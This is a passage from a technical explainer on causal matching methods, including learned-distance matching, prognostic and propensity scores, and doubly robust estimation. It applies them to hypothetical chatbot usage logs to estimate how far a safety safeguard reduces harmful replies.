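Without the safeguard, a prior violation raises the chance of a harmful reply by 30 percentage points. The absolute coefficients sum to 0.40 without the safeguard and 0.20 with it. The relative weight of a prior violation is therefore 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 in the model without the safeguard and 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 in the model with it.

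Conversation A had the safeguard. It comes from a five-year-old account with a prior violation, and its prompt has a risk of 0.2, so its covariates are (1, 0.2, 5). Two conversations without the safeguard are available as partners: B = (1, 0.6, 0), from a new account with a violation, and C = (0, 0.2, 5), from an old account with a clean record. The learned distances are

d(A, B) = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0 × 5 = 0.10

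d(A, C) = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0.75

so A goes with B. With equal weights of 1, the distances would be 5.4 and 1, and A would go with C. Rescaling account age to run from 0 to 1 would not fix this, because the distances would become 1.4 and 1.

Whether the safeguard seems to work depends on which conversation A is matched with. Suppose the predicted rate of harmful replies is 5% without the safeguard and 2% with it when all three covariates are zero. For conversations like A, the models then predict 18% with the safeguard and 37% without it, an effect of −19 points. The prediction for B is 41%, so matching with B gives −23 points on average, which slightly overstates the reduction. The prediction for C is 7%, so matching with C gives +11 points, and the safeguard would appear to increase harmful replies even though it roughly halves them.

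### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 5.1 in the paper explains why a small distance keeps this error small. It assumes that the expected outcome f is a linear function of the covariates and, for one side of the comparison at a time, uses the absolute coefficients themselves as weights. Then

|f(Xᵢ) − f(Xⱼ)| = |Σₗ βₗ(Xᵢₗ − Xⱼₗ)| ≤ Σₗ |βₗ| |Xᵢₗ − Xⱼₗ| = d(i, j)

The gap in expected outcomes is never larger than the distance. For A and C, the gap and the distance without the safeguard are both 0.30. The distance is larger when differences offset each other, as they do between B and a conversation with no prior violation but a prompt risk of 1. The violation makes B riskier by 0.30 and the prompt makes it less risky by 0.04, so the gap is 0.26 and the distance is 0.34.

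LCM's actual weights are averages of two sets of rescaled coefficients, so the bound needs a correction. By the same reasoning, the gap on either side is at most twice the sum of that side's absolute coefficients, multiplied by the LCM distance. For A and B without the safeguard, the bound is 2 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.08, and the actual gap is 0.04. An analyst could report this bound for each match, though its accuracy depends on how well the linear model fits.

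Theorem 5.2 compares these weights with alternatives that have the same total. At a given distance ε, the largest possible gap in expected outcomes is ε times the largest ratio |βₗ|/Mₗ. When the weights equal the absolute coefficients, every ratio is 1. Any other division of the same total gives some relevant covariate less weight than its absolute coefficient, so its ratio exceeds 1. In the example without the safeguard, the total is 0.40. If prior violation and prompt risk each got 0.20, the largest ratio would be 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and the expected outcomes of two conversations 0.10 apart could differ by 15 points instead of 10. If all three covariates shared the total equally, the gap could reach 22.5 points.

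The guarantee is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that these weights give the most accurate estimates on average. It also assumes that the coefficients are known and that the covariates can take any value, which yes-or-no features cannot.

A linear model can also predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, so a logistic model is more natural for an outcome such as "harmful or not". Li and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic models, using a weighted Euclidean distance. Weights proportional to the absolute values of the logistic coefficients minimise an upper limit on how fast the probability can change with distance.

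Theorem 5.3, the convergence result behind the argument's second premise, does not assume linearity. It requires only that every relevant covariate has some weight and that the expected outcome changes smoothly. Lanners and colleagues prove it by noting that, under these conditions, two units close on all the relevant covariates must have similar expected outcomes. An earlier result from *MALTS* shows that nearest-neighbour estimates converge on the true effects under any distance with this property. Li and colleagues add a condition for their version, which is that the number of neighbours, K, must grow, but more slowly than the number of units. If K is the square root of the number of units, a log of 10,000 conversations uses 100 neighbours (1%) and a log of a million uses 1,000 (0.1%), so the larger log gives less noisy estimates from closer neighbours.

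The linear model therefore only has to select the right variables. If harm rises steeply with prompt risk and then levels off, a straight line has the wrong shape but still slopes upward, so prompt risk gets a weight. The shape then comes from the matched conversations. Under some technical conditions, LASSO provably selects the right variables when the expected outcome is a function of a single weighted sum of the covariates, as in a logistic curve. If prompt risk matters only for new accounts, that guarantee doesn't apply, although LASSO may still select both covariates.

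A linear model can miss a U-shaped relationship between a covariate and the outcome. Lanners and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to the square of one covariate, whose values were symmetric around zero, so a linear model would find no relationship. Replacing LASSO with a shallow decision tree gave more accurate estimates. The simulation assigned treatment by a coin flip, so missing the covariate made the estimates noisier without confounding them. In a usage log, missing a covariate that also affects who gets the safeguard would bias the result.

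### Prognostic scores and other learned distances

An older approach matches on the predicted outcome. *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score* (Hansen, 2008) set out the theory of the *prognostic score*, a summary of the covariates that contains all their information about the outcome without treatment. In simple cases it is the predicted outcome without the safeguard. According to *Multiply robust matching estimators of average and quantile treatment effects* (2020), economists had already proposed in 2004 to match on predictions from outcome regressions.

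The score replaces hundreds of covariates with a single number. With overlap and no hidden confounding, conclusions based on the correct score are as valid as those based on all the covariates. The weakness is that very different units can have the same score. A user with past violations who asks a harmless question may have the same predicted rate of harmful replies as a user with a clean record who asks a dangerous one. Matching these two users is legitimate if the model is right, even though the match looks wrong to anyone who reads it.

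A prognostic score also depends on the model's exact predictions, whereas LCM needs only the weights. This matters because, according to Stuart, a wrongly specified outcome model biases estimates more than a wrongly specified model of who gets the treatment. Aikens, Greaves and Baiocchi (2019), in *Using the Prognostic Score to Reduce Heterogeneity in Observational Studies*, describe two more problems. The analyst can't check whether the score balances the outcomes the treated units would have had without treatment, because nobody observes those outcomes. The score is also an extrapolation if the untreated units used to fit the model are unlike the treated ones.

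To address the extrapolation, Aikens and colleagues suggest finding two similar untreated units for each treated one, then using one of the two, chosen at random, to fit the model and keeping the other for matching. An analyst could fit LCM's model without the safeguard in the same way when a provider has given the safeguard mainly to risky accounts.

MALTS, by Parikh and colleagues, learns the distance weights directly, without a separate outcome model. It predicts each training unit's outcome from other units in the same treatment group, counting closer ones more, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. It can therefore pick up a U-shaped relationship that LASSO would miss. Finding the weights is slow because the method has to compare units with each other repeatedly.

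Both methods learn from outcomes separately for accounts with and without the safeguard. Pooling the two groups can badly bias the estimate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of all accounts are high-risk, and that the safeguard lowers the rate of harmful replies from 20% to 4% for high-risk accounts and from 10% to 2% for low-risk ones. The provider gives it to 75% of high-risk accounts and 25% of low-risk ones. The pooled rate is then 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8% for high-risk accounts and 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8% for low-risk accounts. A model fitted to the pooled data would predict the same rate for both account types, so matching on its predictions would ignore account type. The estimated effect would be −9 points, whereas the true effect on the treated accounts is −14 points.

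*Matching on What Matters* (Johnson, Quistorff and Goldman, 2019) constructs a similar failure with one continuous covariate and argues that such cases are easy to find whenever the effect varies between units. It also shows that an analyst who wants only the effect on the treated can learn the distance from untreated units alone. An earlier paper, *Outcome Based Matching* (Bates and Cloninger, 2018), weights covariates by their coefficients in one regression on the pooled data. It shows that these coefficients mix a covariate's effect on the outcome with its relationship to who gets the treatment.

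Johnson and colleagues also give a reason for caution about LCM. In a simulation with 8,000 units, 50 covariates and a true effect of 1, they used LASSO models of the outcome and the treatment to select covariates, then matched on the selected ones with equal weights. The average estimate was 1.42. Even when they matched on all and only the covariates known to affect the outcome or the treatment, it was 1.29, because close neighbours are scarce when many continuous covariates matter. The error from imperfect matches shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of units and k the number of such covariates. With ten such covariates, going from 8,000 conversations to a million would cut this error by only about 40%.

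LCM's unequal weights should help. In their own simulations, Lanners and colleagues found that LCM did better than equal weighting of the covariates LASSO selected, and about as well as equal weighting of the covariates known to matter. But those simulations had only two to five relevant covariates. If harm in a real log depends on thirty, LCM could still produce poor matches even if it identified all of them.

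Finding neighbours in very large logs also takes a lot of computation. *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* (Hu and He, 2026) reduces each unit to two numbers: its distance from the average treated unit, and its position along the line between the treated and untreated averages. It divides the units into cells on a grid of these two numbers and matches within cells, without fitting an outcome model. The main computation took 6.8 minutes on a single processor core for 11.9 million treated records from an online advertising dataset.

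This speed requires an extra assumption, that the two numbers capture all the confounding. Hu and He tested the method on data from a randomised advertising campaign after removing treated records in a way that created confounding. In their main test, with 30,000 treated records, no covariate's average differed between the matched groups by more than about 0.012 standard deviations. Yet the estimated effect was off by about 7 percentage points, when the true effect was about 1 point. Another method, which matches within coarse categories, had even better balance and a larger error, and the other matching methods also had large errors. These results show that an analyst can't judge a matched estimate by covariate balance alone. The test didn't include LCM, so we don't know whether LCM would have done better.

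### How accurate the method has been

In their main test, Lanners and colleagues used data on 10,000 students in 76 schools. The covariates came from a real trial of a programme on students' beliefs about learning. The organisers of a statistics competition had simulated the treatment assignments and outcomes, so the true average effect was known to be 0.24. LCM gave an estimate of 0.249, while matching on prognostic scores gave 0.251 with a linear model and 0.260 with a more flexible one.

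LCM therefore had no meaningful advantage in estimating the average effect, but its matched groups were closer on students' prior achievement, which influenced who got the treatment, and on the school's average beliefs, which influenced how well it worked. LCM did less well on rare categories. Three ethnic groups that made up 1.8%, 6.2% and 9.5% of the sample were harder to match, and LCM sometimes matched students who differed on these categories to get closer matches on other covariates. A safety team may be particularly interested in rare categories, such as accounts with a previous ban or users writing in an uncommon language. An analyst can require exact agreement on a few of these and use the learned distance for the other covariates.

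LCM estimated effects for individual units more accurately than matching on a linear prognostic score in two simulations where the outcome was nonlinear, although both methods used the same LASSO models. The simulations had 5,000 units and 100 covariates, and the outcome depended on sines or exponentials of a few covariates. LCM remained accurate with 500 covariates and only 500 units in each training part. These simulations suited LCM in one respect, because a straight line could partly capture how the relevant covariates related to the outcome.

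Li and colleagues also found an advantage over prognostic scores. Their version of the method separates a treatment's effect on whether an event happens from its effect on when, and learns a different distance for each. A provider could use it to check whether refusals make more users leave or only make the same users leave sooner. In simulations with 20,000 units, the average error in the estimated effect on the event's probability was between 7.6 and 8.7 percentage points across four settings, compared with 8.4 to 15.4 for prognostic scores. A standard survival regression without matching estimated this effect more accurately in three of the four settings, but was much less accurate on timing.

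Speed is LCM's clearest advantage over earlier methods that learn a distance. Lanners and colleagues timed it on two series of datasets, one with 64 covariates and up to 8,192 units, the other with 2,048 units and up to 1,024 covariates. It was orders of magnitude faster than MALTS and two other methods, and MALTS ran out of memory on the largest dataset in each series. With only eight relevant covariates, LCM stayed accurate as irrelevant ones were added, while MALTS and genetic matching became less accurate. The comparison with genetic matching was uneven because that method used one neighbour per unit and LCM used ten.

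In a simulation with 2,500 units, 25 relevant covariates and 125 irrelevant ones, LCM was also about as accurate as several machine-learning methods that estimate effects without matching. Fitting a regression within larger matched groups made it more accurate. In another simulation, the best results came from finding 25 neighbours by prognostic score and then keeping the five closest by LCM's distance. An analyst who cares most about accuracy therefore has little reason to use LCM alone.

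All of these tests use far less data than a provider's log contains. They also assume independent units, and Lanners and colleagues say the method still needs to be extended to data where units affect one another or change over time. Usage logs have both features. The tests support LCM as a fast way to get tight matches when a modest number of recorded covariates matter. They are weaker evidence for how well it would work on a log with millions of conversations, rare harm and repeat users.

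### Can people check the matches by reading them?

Since prognostic scores estimated the average effect in the school data about as well as LCM did, the case for LCM depends heavily on *auditability*. By this, Lanners and colleagues mean that experts can inspect the matched groups, look for errors in the data and argue about whether the assumptions hold. Parikh and colleagues also suggest that examining matched groups may reveal unmeasured confounders.

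This is plausible for conversations, because the text contains far more than the covariates. Suppose an analyst matches two conversations on prior violations, prompt risk and topic. A reader sees that one user is preparing a course on computer security, while the other is trying to break into a particular company's server. If users of the second kind keep appearing in the conversations without the safeguard, the covariates should include the user's purpose, and the analyst can add it and match again.

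Tight matches make this kind of reading easier. If two matched conversations look very different on an important covariate, that is a warning sign under LCM, but they may be a good match under a prognostic score, where the reader can't easily tell a sound pair from a mistake.

Experts can also check the weights if the covariates are interpretable. For example, an expert who sees that past violations have a weight of zero can object. But if the covariates are the hundreds of numbers that a language model produces to represent a prompt's meaning, an expert cannot interpret a large weight on number 417. A log analysis that relies on such numbers loses much of LCM's transparency, even though the formula is the same. Weights that look sensible can also miss some confounders. *A Two-Stage Interpretable Matching Framework for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that outcome-based importance often overlooks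 confounders tied strongly to the treatment but weakly to the outcome.

The argument for auditability is stronger than the evidence for it. Lanners and colleagues measured how close the matches were, but not whether people who read them caught mistakes. A convincing test would be to plant a confounder in the data, hide its column, and check whether readers notice. Readers also see only a sample of the matched groups. If 3% of groups have a serious flaw, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but the reader still has to recognise it. Some confounders can't be seen in the text at all, such as whether a user has a second account with another provider.

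Readers can introduce bias as well. Someone who knows which conversation had the safeguard and which reply was harmful may find reasons to reject the pairs that make the safeguard look bad. The provider should therefore show readers only the account history and the text from before the starting moment, and should decide in advance what justifies rejecting a match.

Privacy limits how much of the logged text anyone can read, and under retention terms like OpenAI's, the text may already have been deleted. The European Union's data protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, although it makes some allowance for statistical research. Having a few trained reviewers read a few hundred opening prompts, with names removed, would be easier to justify under such a rule than giving open access to whole conversations. Outside auditors may get only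 a table of covariates, which would let them confirm that the matches are close on the recorded features but not find a confounder that nobody recorded.

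## How a learned distance can lose a confounder

The argument's second premise is that conversations close under the learned distance are also close on every recorded confounder. The premise fails if the outcome model gives a confounder no weight. It can also fail when the weight is right but there are few close matches.

### Which features are safe to drop

De and Huling (2025), in *Data adaptive covariate balancing for causal effect estimation for high dimensional data*, distinguish confounders from three other kinds of covariate. An *instrumental variable* affects only exposure (whether a unit gets the safeguard), a *precision variable* affects only the outcome, and a *null variable* affects neither. They show that the bias of a weighted comparison comes from imbalances in features that affect the outcome, so an imbalance in an instrumental variable adds no bias.

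Suppose a provider installs a filter in one data centre at a time. The data centre then strongly predicts which conversations have the filter, but if it has no other connection with harmful replies, the distance can leave it out. Matching on the data centre would make partners harder to find for no benefit, and could also worsen existing bias. *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020) gives the same warning about text that affects only exposure. Among conversations with similar values of such a feature, differences in exposure are due more to other causes, which may include a confounder the analyst has missed.

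### A five-point confounder that reverses the result

A feature with a weak effect on the outcome can still be an important confounder if it strongly affects exposure. In a hypothetical log, a provider gives a safeguard mainly to accounts with a past warning, and a past warning adds 5 percentage points to the rate of harmful replies.

| | With the safeguard | Without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
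| Share of conversations from warned accounts | 70% | 10% |
| Harmful replies, warned accounts | 7% | 9% |
| Harmful replies, other accounts | 2% | 4% |
| Harmful replies, all accounts | 5.5% | 4.5% |

The safeguard lowers the rate by 2 points in both types of account, yet the overall rate is 1 point higher with it. If the distance ignores warnings, and no other covariate stands in for them, matching will reproduce the misleading +1. The bias is

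effect of the feature on the outcome × difference in how common it is = 5 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 3 points

and −2 + 3 = +1.

LASSO could easily drop this feature if the training part is small. If the training part has 500 conversations with the safeguard, 350 of them from warned accounts, and 500 without it, 50 of them from warned accounts, then the 5-point gap between warned and other accounts is about 2.8 standard errors with the safeguard and 1.2 without it. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen, 2012) recommends a penalty that, with 200 uncorrelated covariates, keeps only features whose effects are at least about four standard errors from zero. A threshold of two standard errors would let in about nine irrelevant features by chance.

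Lanners and colleagues choose the penalty by cross-validation, which often gives a milder penalty. But cross-validation picks the penalty that best predicts harmful replies, and it may still drop warnings because they explain only about 1% of the variation in those replies with the safeguard and 0.5% without it. A model of exposure would easily pick up warnings, because the 60-point gap in how common they are with and without the safeguard is more than 20 standard errors.

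With 10,000 conversations on each side, LASSO would keep warnings but would probably still drop a feature with the same imbalance that added only 1 point to the harm rate. Dropping that feature would bias the estimate by 0.6 points, more than twice its standard error of about 0.26 points, so most 95% confidence intervals would miss the true effect. Belloni and colleagues show in the *Supplementary Appendix* (2013) to their paper that the problem persists as samples grow, because at any sample size some confounders are weak enough for an outcome-only selection to miss but strong enough to distort the result.

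LCM has some protection against this because it gives a feature weight if either of its two outcome models selects it. But Lanners and colleagues acknowledge that their method suffers from confounding bias when it fails to find the right covariates.

*Doubly Robust Matching Estimators for High Dimensional Confounding Adjustment* (Antonelli, Cefalu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how large the error can be with a simulation of 200 units and 1,000 covariates. Four of the covariates were confounders, and two of those were only weakly related to the outcome. The true effect was 1. The average estimate was off by 0.49 without adjustment, and still off by 0.29 after adjusting for covariates that LASSO chose using only their relationship to the outcome. This is a harder setting than most usage logs, which have far more units than covariates.

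### Curves, overlapping covariates and rare harms

Even a strong confounder can drop out of the distance if its relationship with harm is U-shaped. Suppose that, without the safeguard, 10% of replies to short and long prompts are harmful, as are 4% of replies to medium ones. If short and long prompts are equally common, the best straight line through these rates is flat, and LASSO gives prompt length no weight. If 80% of the conversations with the safeguard have short or long prompts, against 40% of those without it, the bias is 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 percentage points.

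For such cases, Lanners and colleagues replace LASSO with a shallow decision tree, which predicts by splitting the data on one covariate at a time. Each covariate's weight is its *Gini importance*, the total improvement in prediction from the splits that use it. Here one split can separate short prompts from the rest, and another can separate long prompts from medium ones.

Trees can miss features too. Suppose harm is common when new accounts ask about code and when old accounts ask about anything else, but neither account age nor topic predicts harm by itself. Splitting on either feature alone then doesn't improve the prediction, so a tree-building program that evaluates only one split at a time may stop before using either. An analyst who suspects that such a combination matters can add it as a separate covariate.

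Covariates that measure nearly the same thing share importance. A log might record warnings, blocked prompts and an overall abuse score for each account. If the three were exact copies on the same scale, LCM would compute the same distances whether LASSO gave one of them a coefficient of 0.3 or each of them 0.1, because the Manhattan distance adds the weighted gaps. A Euclidean distance squares the weighted gaps before adding them, so three weights of 0.1 would count as a single weight of only about 0.17.

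The greater danger is that LASSO keeps one of these covariates and drops a correlated one that determines exposure. Suppose it keeps warnings and drops blocked prompts, but the provider assigns the safeguard based on blocked prompts. Among accounts with the same number of warnings, 50% of those with the safeguard might have a blocked prompt, compared with 20% of those without it. If a blocked prompt adds 4 percentage points to the harm rate, a perfect match on warnings still leaves a bias of 1.2 points.

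Rare harms make all of these mistakes more likely. If the harm rate is 1% and the training part has 2,000 conversations without the safeguard, about 20 of them contain harmful replies. A feature that doubles the risk and occurs in 10% of conversations would appear in three or four of those 20 on average, compared with two if it had no effect. That difference is too small for any model to detect reliably.

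When harm is rare, it therefore makes sense to learn the distance from a larger share of the data than LCM normally uses. The analyst could also learn it from a more common outcome, such as a high moderation score, but this works only if the features that drive the scores also drive the harm.

### When the nearest neighbours are not close

A confounder with the right weight can still be out of balance after matching. In the warnings example, only 10% of the conversations without the safeguard come from warned accounts, and many of those may be poor partners in other respects. If 70% of the conversations with the safeguard come from warned accounts but only 40% of their partners do, the remaining bias is 5 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 1.5 points, and the estimated effect is −0.5 instead of −2.

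LCM gives this kind of mismatch little weight. If the coefficient is 0.05 for warnings and 0.5 for prompt risk (which runs from 0 to 1), a mismatch on warnings counts the same as a gap of 0.1 in prompt risk. Accepting that mismatch is reasonable for a single pair. But warned accounts are common in one group and rare in the other, so the mismatches mostly go in the same direction and don't cancel out over thousands of pairs.

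The analyst should therefore compare the matched groups on every recorded covariate, including those with a weight of zero, and multiply each remaining imbalance by that covariate's plausible effect on the outcome. For example, if a feature might add 5 points to the harm rate, a 30-point imbalance in it could bias the estimate by 1.5 points, which is too large to ignore when the estimated effect is half a point.

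### What gets lost when prompts become numbers

An analyst has to turn each prompt into covariates before fitting any of these models. A *topic model* describes a prompt by how much of it belongs to each of several topics. An *embedding* represents a prompt as a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts that have similar meanings. A language model can also label each prompt, for example by whether it asks for step-by-step instructions.

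All of these can discard the detail that affects both refusal and harm. A prompt about storing a toxic chemical safely and a prompt about releasing it in a crowded room share a topic and many words, so a topic model or embedding may place them close together, but a refusal policy would ideally block only the second. Roberts and colleagues give a similar example from Chinese social media: censors would distinguish a holiday parade from a political protest, but a summary of the text might not.

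Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, derive the bias that results when a text contains only part of the confounder. The same formula applies to a summary of a prompt. Let X be the full set of confounders, S the summary, and μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) the expected outcomes with and without the safeguard. Among units with summary s,

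bias(s) = (E[μ₁(X) | T=1, S=s] − E[μ₁(X) | S=s]) − (E[μ₀(X) | T=0, S=s] − E[μ₀(X) | S=s])

Each set of parentheses is one side's expected outcome minus what it would be if that side had the same mix of prompts as everyone with that summary. Suppose 1,000 prompts with the safeguard and 1,000 without it all have the summary "toxic chemicals". With the safeguard, 60% of the prompts are requests for something dangerous, compared with 20% without it. Dangerous prompts get harmful replies 10% of the time with the safeguard and 20% without it, and other prompts never do. Overall, 40% of the prompts are dangerous, so the true average effect is 4% − 8% = −4 points. The observed difference is 6% − 4% = +2 points. The formula gives a bias of (6 − 4) − (4 − 8) = 6 points, which is the difference between the observed +2 and the true −4.

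Ma and colleagues considered medical chatbots that read patients' own descriptions of their symptoms. Their correction requires training data that records the true confounders. To apply it to a usage log, people would have to label the missing detail in a sample of prompts.

Roberts and colleagues try to keep more of the relevant detail by matching texts on both their topics and a score for how strongly their words predict exposure. Matching on the probability of exposure alone could pair a post about protests with one about pornography, because both are likely to be censored, while matching on topics alone could pair a post about a parade with one about a protest.

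One study used the method to examine how censorship affects Chinese social media users, a question much like how a refusal affects a chatbot user. It compared users whose posts were censored with others who had written similar posts and had similar histories of posting and censorship. The censored users were more likely to be censored again but did not post less. The study could not determine whether censors had flagged these users or whether the users had moved on to more sensitive topics. In a separate study of how an author's perceived gender affects citations, the method gave results similar to an analysis that relied on hand-coded descriptions of the articles.

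*Matching with Text Data* (2018) evaluated 130 text-matching methods using human ratings of 505 pairs of documents. Methods that compared documents' word counts by cosine distance did particularly well. Such methods suit an analyst who wants matches that look sensible to readers, but two documents can look alike and still differ on a detail that confounds the comparison.

Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) instead change the embedding itself in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*. They train BERT, an early language model, to predict exposure and the outcome while it keeps learning to fill in missing words. In one test, they combined real Reddit comments with simulated scores, so the true effect was known to be 1.00. An unadjusted comparison gave 1.24. Adjusting with BERT's standard embeddings gave about −15, while the adapted embeddings gave 1.07 or 1.15, depending on the estimator.

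Adapting the embedding didn't always help. With little confounding and noisier scores, the unadjusted estimate was 0.99, while the adapted embeddings gave 1.50 and 2.07. On a second dataset, of computer-science papers, an ordinary topic model did about as well as the adapted BERT. All of these tests used regression, so they don't show how well the embeddings would work in a matching distance.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that if adjusting for the full text would remove the confounding, so would adjusting for a summary that keeps either everything that predicts the outcome with and without treatment, or everything that predicts exposure. *Neural Score Matching for High-Dimensional Causal Inference* (Clivio, Falck and colleagues, 2022) uses a related classical result that a summary balances all the covariates if and only if the probability of exposure can be calculated from it.

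These results suggest a check. The analyst trains one model to predict exposure from the full prompt and another to predict it from the summary, then does the same for the outcome. If the full prompt predicts both exposure and the outcome clearly better than the summary does, the summary may have lost a confounder. If the summary predicts either one as well as the full prompt does, that is some evidence that it hasn't, provided the full-prompt models are good.

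Labels are easier to read than embeddings, but even fairly accurate ones can leave much of the bias in place. In the five-point example, suppose a label identifies the confounding feature correctly 90% of the time, both with and without the safeguard. The feature is rare without the safeguard, so half of the positive labels there are wrong. After exact matching on the label, 70% of the conversations with the safeguard have the feature, but only about 33% of their partners do. About 1.8 of the original 3 points of bias remain, so the estimated effect is −0.2 instead of the true −2.

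### Selecting covariates from both models

If the outcome model misses a confounder, a model of exposure may still include it. Belloni and colleagues use both models in a method they call *post-double-selection*. One LASSO predicts exposure from all the covariates and another predicts the outcome. An ordinary regression then estimates the effect, controlling for every covariate that either LASSO selected.

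In the warnings example, the exposure model would almost certainly select warnings. A confounder that both models miss is likely to be only weakly related to both exposure and the outcome. Since the bias is the product of these two relationships, it should be small. For example, a feature that adds 1 percentage point to the harm rate and is 5 percentage points more common in one group would cause a bias of only 0.05 percentage points.

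Belloni and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples even if the selection is imperfect. The main condition is that a fairly small number of covariates can capture nearly all the confounding. They applied the method to a well-known study that linked abortion to lower crime rates in US states. The method selected each state's initial abortion rate as a control, and with that control included, the estimate became too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

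Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, found substantial bias even in simulations with 10,000 observations and 4,000 covariates, only five of which mattered, because both LASSOs missed the same confounders. LASSO is more likely to miss a confounder that varies little, such as a rare category. They recommend checking whether the estimate changes under a larger penalty and adding controls based on prior knowledge. When there are fewer covariates than observations, they also suggest running a regression on all of them. A provider with 20,000 conversations and 200 covariates could easily run such a regression as a check on LCM.

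To match after double selection, the analyst must also assign weights to the added covariates. *A Two-Stage Interpretable Matching Framework for Causal Inference* ranks covariates by averaging their importance in an outcome model and an exposure model. It starts with exact matches on all covariates, then drops the least important ones one at a time until each treated unit has a match. Averaging helps keep weak confounders in the match, but it also ranks instrumental variables higher. If the data centre has an importance of 0.8 for exposure and 0 for harm, its average is 0.4, which could place it above prompt risk. Alternatively, the analyst can refit the outcome models on all the selected covariates, without a penalty, and use those coefficients as weights.

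De and Huling use a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict exposure and the outcome together. Two units count as similar if they often end up in the same final branch. The forest can detect curved relationships that LASSO would miss. But their theory covers only a simplified forest, and the method weights units without forming matched groups.

### Matching on both scores

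Antonelli and colleagues match units that are close on both the prognostic score and the *propensity score*, the predicted probability of getting the safeguard.

They prove that this method is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data the estimate approaches the true effect if either score's model is correct. The proof assumes that the size of the effect doesn't depend on the covariates. When it does, the result still holds for the average effect on the treated, but extending it to the average effect over all units requires a third score, the predicted outcome with the safeguard.

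In the simulation with 1,000 covariates, matching on the prognostic score alone was off by 0.242 on average, matching on both scores by 0.085, and post-double-selection by 0.075. When the true relationships were curved, so that both score models were wrong, matching on both scores was off by 0.067, compared with 0.253 for the prognostic score alone and 0.365 for post-double-selection. But the two-score estimates varied more across simulated datasets, so their mean squared error, which counts both bias and variability, was 0.133, only slightly below the 0.140 for the prognostic score alone.

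Antonelli and colleagues compared the opioid prescriptions of men and women across 205,934 surgeries, using 3,696 covariates from insurance records. The LASSO for the outcome kept 467 covariates, and the LASSO for patients' sex kept 1,823. Matching on the prognostic score alone suggested that men received slightly more medication, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Matching on both scores found no clear difference. The true difference is unknown, so this doesn't prove that the second answer is better, but it shows that the choice of model can change the conclusion even with a large dataset.

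Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical recommendations on double score matching for estimating causal effects*, suggest instead putting every covariate into the prognostic score but limiting the propensity score to those that a penalised outcome model selects. This keeps instrumental variables out of the propensity score, but it also leaves out any confounder that the outcome model missed, so the prognostic score has to account for it. They caution that their advice rests on simulations with normally distributed covariates and outcomes. For a log with many weak confounders and a rare yes-or-no outcome, selecting covariates from both models seems safer.

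Matching on two scores, like matching on the prognostic score alone, is less readable than LCM. Analysts could instead add the propensity score to LCM's distance as a covariate, which would keep pairs similar on the features that matter most for harm.

### Correcting the estimate with a regression

A regression can correct for the remaining differences within matched pairs. For the average effect on n₁ treated units, where j(i) is the partner of unit i and μ̂₀ is the predicted outcome without the safeguard, the corrected estimate is

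(1/n₁) Σᵢ [ (Yᵢ − Yⱼ₍ᵢ₎) − (μ̂₀(Xᵢ) − μ̂₀(Xⱼ₍ᵢ₎)) ]

In the earlier hand calculation, the predicted harm rate without the safeguard was 37% for conversation A and 41% for its match, B. Matching A with B gave an average effect of −23 points. The correction is 37 − 41 = −4 points, so the corrected effect is −23 − (−4) = −19 points, which is the true effect in that example. Matching A with C, a poor match with a predicted rate of 7%, gave an average effect of 11 points, but the corrected effect is again 11 − (37 − 7) = −19 points.

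The correction worked perfectly for C because the regression was exactly right. In practice, the correction is safer for small gaps, where an error in the regression has less effect. It can't help with a confounder that the regression has dropped, because the regression predicts no difference due to that feature. Zhang and colleagues describe a version for two-score matching in which the regression uses only the scores. The bias this version removes becomes negligible in large samples, but the correction may improve estimates in smaller ones.

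*Augmented inverse-probability weighting* combines an outcome model with a propensity score without forming pairs. Writing ê(X) for the estimated propensity score, the average effect over n units is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ μ̂₁(Xᵢ) − μ̂₀(Xᵢ) + Tᵢ(Yᵢ − μ̂₁(Xᵢ))/ê(Xᵢ) − (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − μ̂₀(Xᵢ))/(1 − ê(Xᵢ)) ]

The first two terms are the outcome model's estimate. The remaining terms add back the model's errors, giving more weight to units that were unlikely to be in the group they are in. This estimator is also doubly robust.

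The warnings example shows how the correction works. Suppose the two sides have equal numbers of conversations and the outcome model ignores warnings, so it predicts 5.5% with the safeguard and 4.5% without it for everyone, an effect of +1 percentage point. The propensity score includes warnings, so it is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10) = 0.875 for warned accounts and 0.30/(0.30 + 0.90) = 0.25 for the others. Warned accounts make up 40% of all conversations, so the true average rates are 0.4 × 7% + 0.6 × 2% = 4% with the safeguard and 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 4% = 6% without it. The weighted errors average 4 − 5.5 = −1.5 points with the safeguard and 6 − 4.5 = +1.5 points without it, and the estimate becomes 1 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2 points.

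Double robustness helps less when LASSO distorts both models. In Antonelli and colleagues' first simulation, a doubly robust estimator that used LASSO predictions directly was off by 0.226. Selecting covariates from both models before applying a doubly robust estimator cut the error to 0.087 but made the estimates more than twice as variable. That would be a poor trade with 200 units but a better one with a million, because random variation is small in a sample that large.

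### What the repairs leave unsolved

All of these repairs can use only the covariates the analyst supplies. If an embedding puts the safe-storage question and the request to release the chemical in the same place, neither model can distinguish the prompts, and combining the models won't help. Nor will it help with a feature that nobody recorded. Double robustness gives no guarantee if both models are wrong, for instance because both fit a straight line to the U-shaped effect of prompt length.

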